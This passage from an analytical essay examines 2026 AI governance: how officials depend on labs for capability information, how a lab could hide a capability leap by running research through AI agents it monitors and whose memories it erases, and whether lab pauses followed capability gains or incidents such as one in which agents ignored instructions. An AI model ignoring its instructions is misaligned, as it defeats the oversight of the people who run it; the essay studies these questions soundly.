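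Governments can reduce this dependence. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urged them to strengthen public institutions that can test models before release and to support independent assessments. Governments already have specialists in some fields. Mowshowitz reported that in early December the National Security Agency and two other American offices issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and joined leading technology companies in urging a rapid change to new forms of encryption. The agency's cryptographers can check claims about codes themselves, but no government has a comparable body of experts to judge whether a model would make better decisions than the people who run an AI company.

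Officials use their own judgement about other countries and about what voters will accept. Bessent, for example, could believe that China would keep going without knowing how Astra performed. Officials' decisions in 2026 appear to rest on these political judgements and on companies' accounts of the technology, with little independent measurement of the models.

### Whether a company could hide a leap in ability

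If officials depend on companies for information, a company could stop them from responding by saying nothing. It would have reason to stay quiet, because news of a sudden leap might make rivals race harder or lead a government to shut the project down or take it over. A company that used its best models mainly for its own research would also have less need to advertise them.

Large secret projects usually fail because too many people know about them. With automated research, fewer people would need to know. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. With 500 people, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. With 20 people directing thousands of AI agents, it is about 18%. Unlike employees, the agents could not talk to their families after work, and the company could monitor them completely and erase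 their memories.

An employee who did speak out might not be believed, because people have heard many exaggerated claims about AI. Critics dismissed Coxon's warning as unsubstantiated, even though he had not claimed to reveal a secret model. A whistleblower would probably need the model's work, or internal documents about it, as proof.

A company would probably struggle to keep such a secret for long. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph, and billions of dollars from investors who want to see results. Foreign spies would also be looking for the secret. But data centres look much the same from above whether they serve customers or run secret research, and a company could raise money by selling weaker models. Outsiders can also misjudge how much computing power a company uses. Kaplan revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less to train than outsiders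 typically thought.

OpenAI's figures show that outsiders can miss an important change for months. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined data on 13 OpenAI models. The logarithm of the models' perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI didn't publish the data until November, and nine months at the new rate amounts to more than five years of progress at the old one.

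OpenAI had released stronger models in the meantime, so this was not a secret leap of the type described above. The public could see that AI was improving, and the company itself may have needed several months to be sure that the trend had changed. But officials who wanted to respond to the acceleration could not measure it. In the fastest case modelled earlier, AI took three months to pass every lab leader, so even a short delay in disclosure could matter.

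OpenAI's later conduct is evidence against a general policy of secrecy. It announced the Astra result within a day of reaching its conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki acknowledged the perplexity figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Anthropic published its own curve within weeks, and Kaplan said he was "responding in kind". OpenAI's disclosure had made it harder for Anthropic to stay silent. But these disclosures were voluntary, and a company that wanted to hide a leap in capability would not take part.

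### Cause or coincidence

The strongest argument that recognition changed decisions is that the summer's incident was frightening because the models were so capable. If a weak model had ignored its instructions in 2023, engineers would have fixed a bug and carried on. Amodei made a similar point when he wrote that the incident did little damage but that a more capable group of agents could have been catastrophic. On this view, the companies paused because the models were becoming more capable, and incidents determined the timing.

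Supporters of this view can also point to Anthropic's November measures, which were meant to limit what models could do to improve their successors. Amodei announced them in an essay about AI surpassing people in one domain after another. Ten days earlier, an Anthropic mathematician had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude had done what he could not. This was some of the best evidence the company's leaders had seen of a model outperforming an expert.

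The timing of that proof is weaker evidence than it looks that the proof led to the delay. Anthropic had planned to start training its next model in November, so it may well have decided on the delay before the proof came out. Major results were also frequent enough that a decision could easily have followed one by chance. Counting only the Jacobian, Navier–Stokes and Riemann results and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, the two weeks after each cover 56 of the 138 days from the first result, on 19 July, to 4 December. A decision on a randomly chosen day in that period would therefore have had about a 40% chance of coming within two weeks after one of them.

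Sceptics have stronger evidence from cases where ability rose without an incident. OpenAI ended its September pause once it had dealt with the cause. Five days later it published solutions to hundreds of open problems, but those results did not lead it to pause again. Amodei warned of superhuman intelligence in January but called for slower progress only after models were speeding up research and an incident had shown what could go wrong. When Alexandr Wang warned in November that people could lose control of superintelligence, Meta did not pause.

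The two sides are partly arguing about different beliefs. Lab leaders clearly believed that models had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and this belief very probably contributed to the pauses and to Anthropic's delay. But someone can believe a model is dangerous without believing it has better judgement than they do, and there is no good evidence that any of the leaders acted on the second belief.

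Leaders who fear a dangerous model can feel safe again after improving its containment, and may go on trusting their own reading of the safety evidence. But if they think the model is better than they are at interpreting that evidence, containment won't solve the problem that their own judgment is less reliable.

The timing of Anthropic's next training run may show which belief is stronger. If the run starts on schedule in January regardless of what the outside evaluators have found, the delay will have provided a few extra weeks and little else. If Anthropic postpones it again because its leaders admit they can't tell whether the safety evidence is sound, that will be the kind of decision the hopeful argument predicts.
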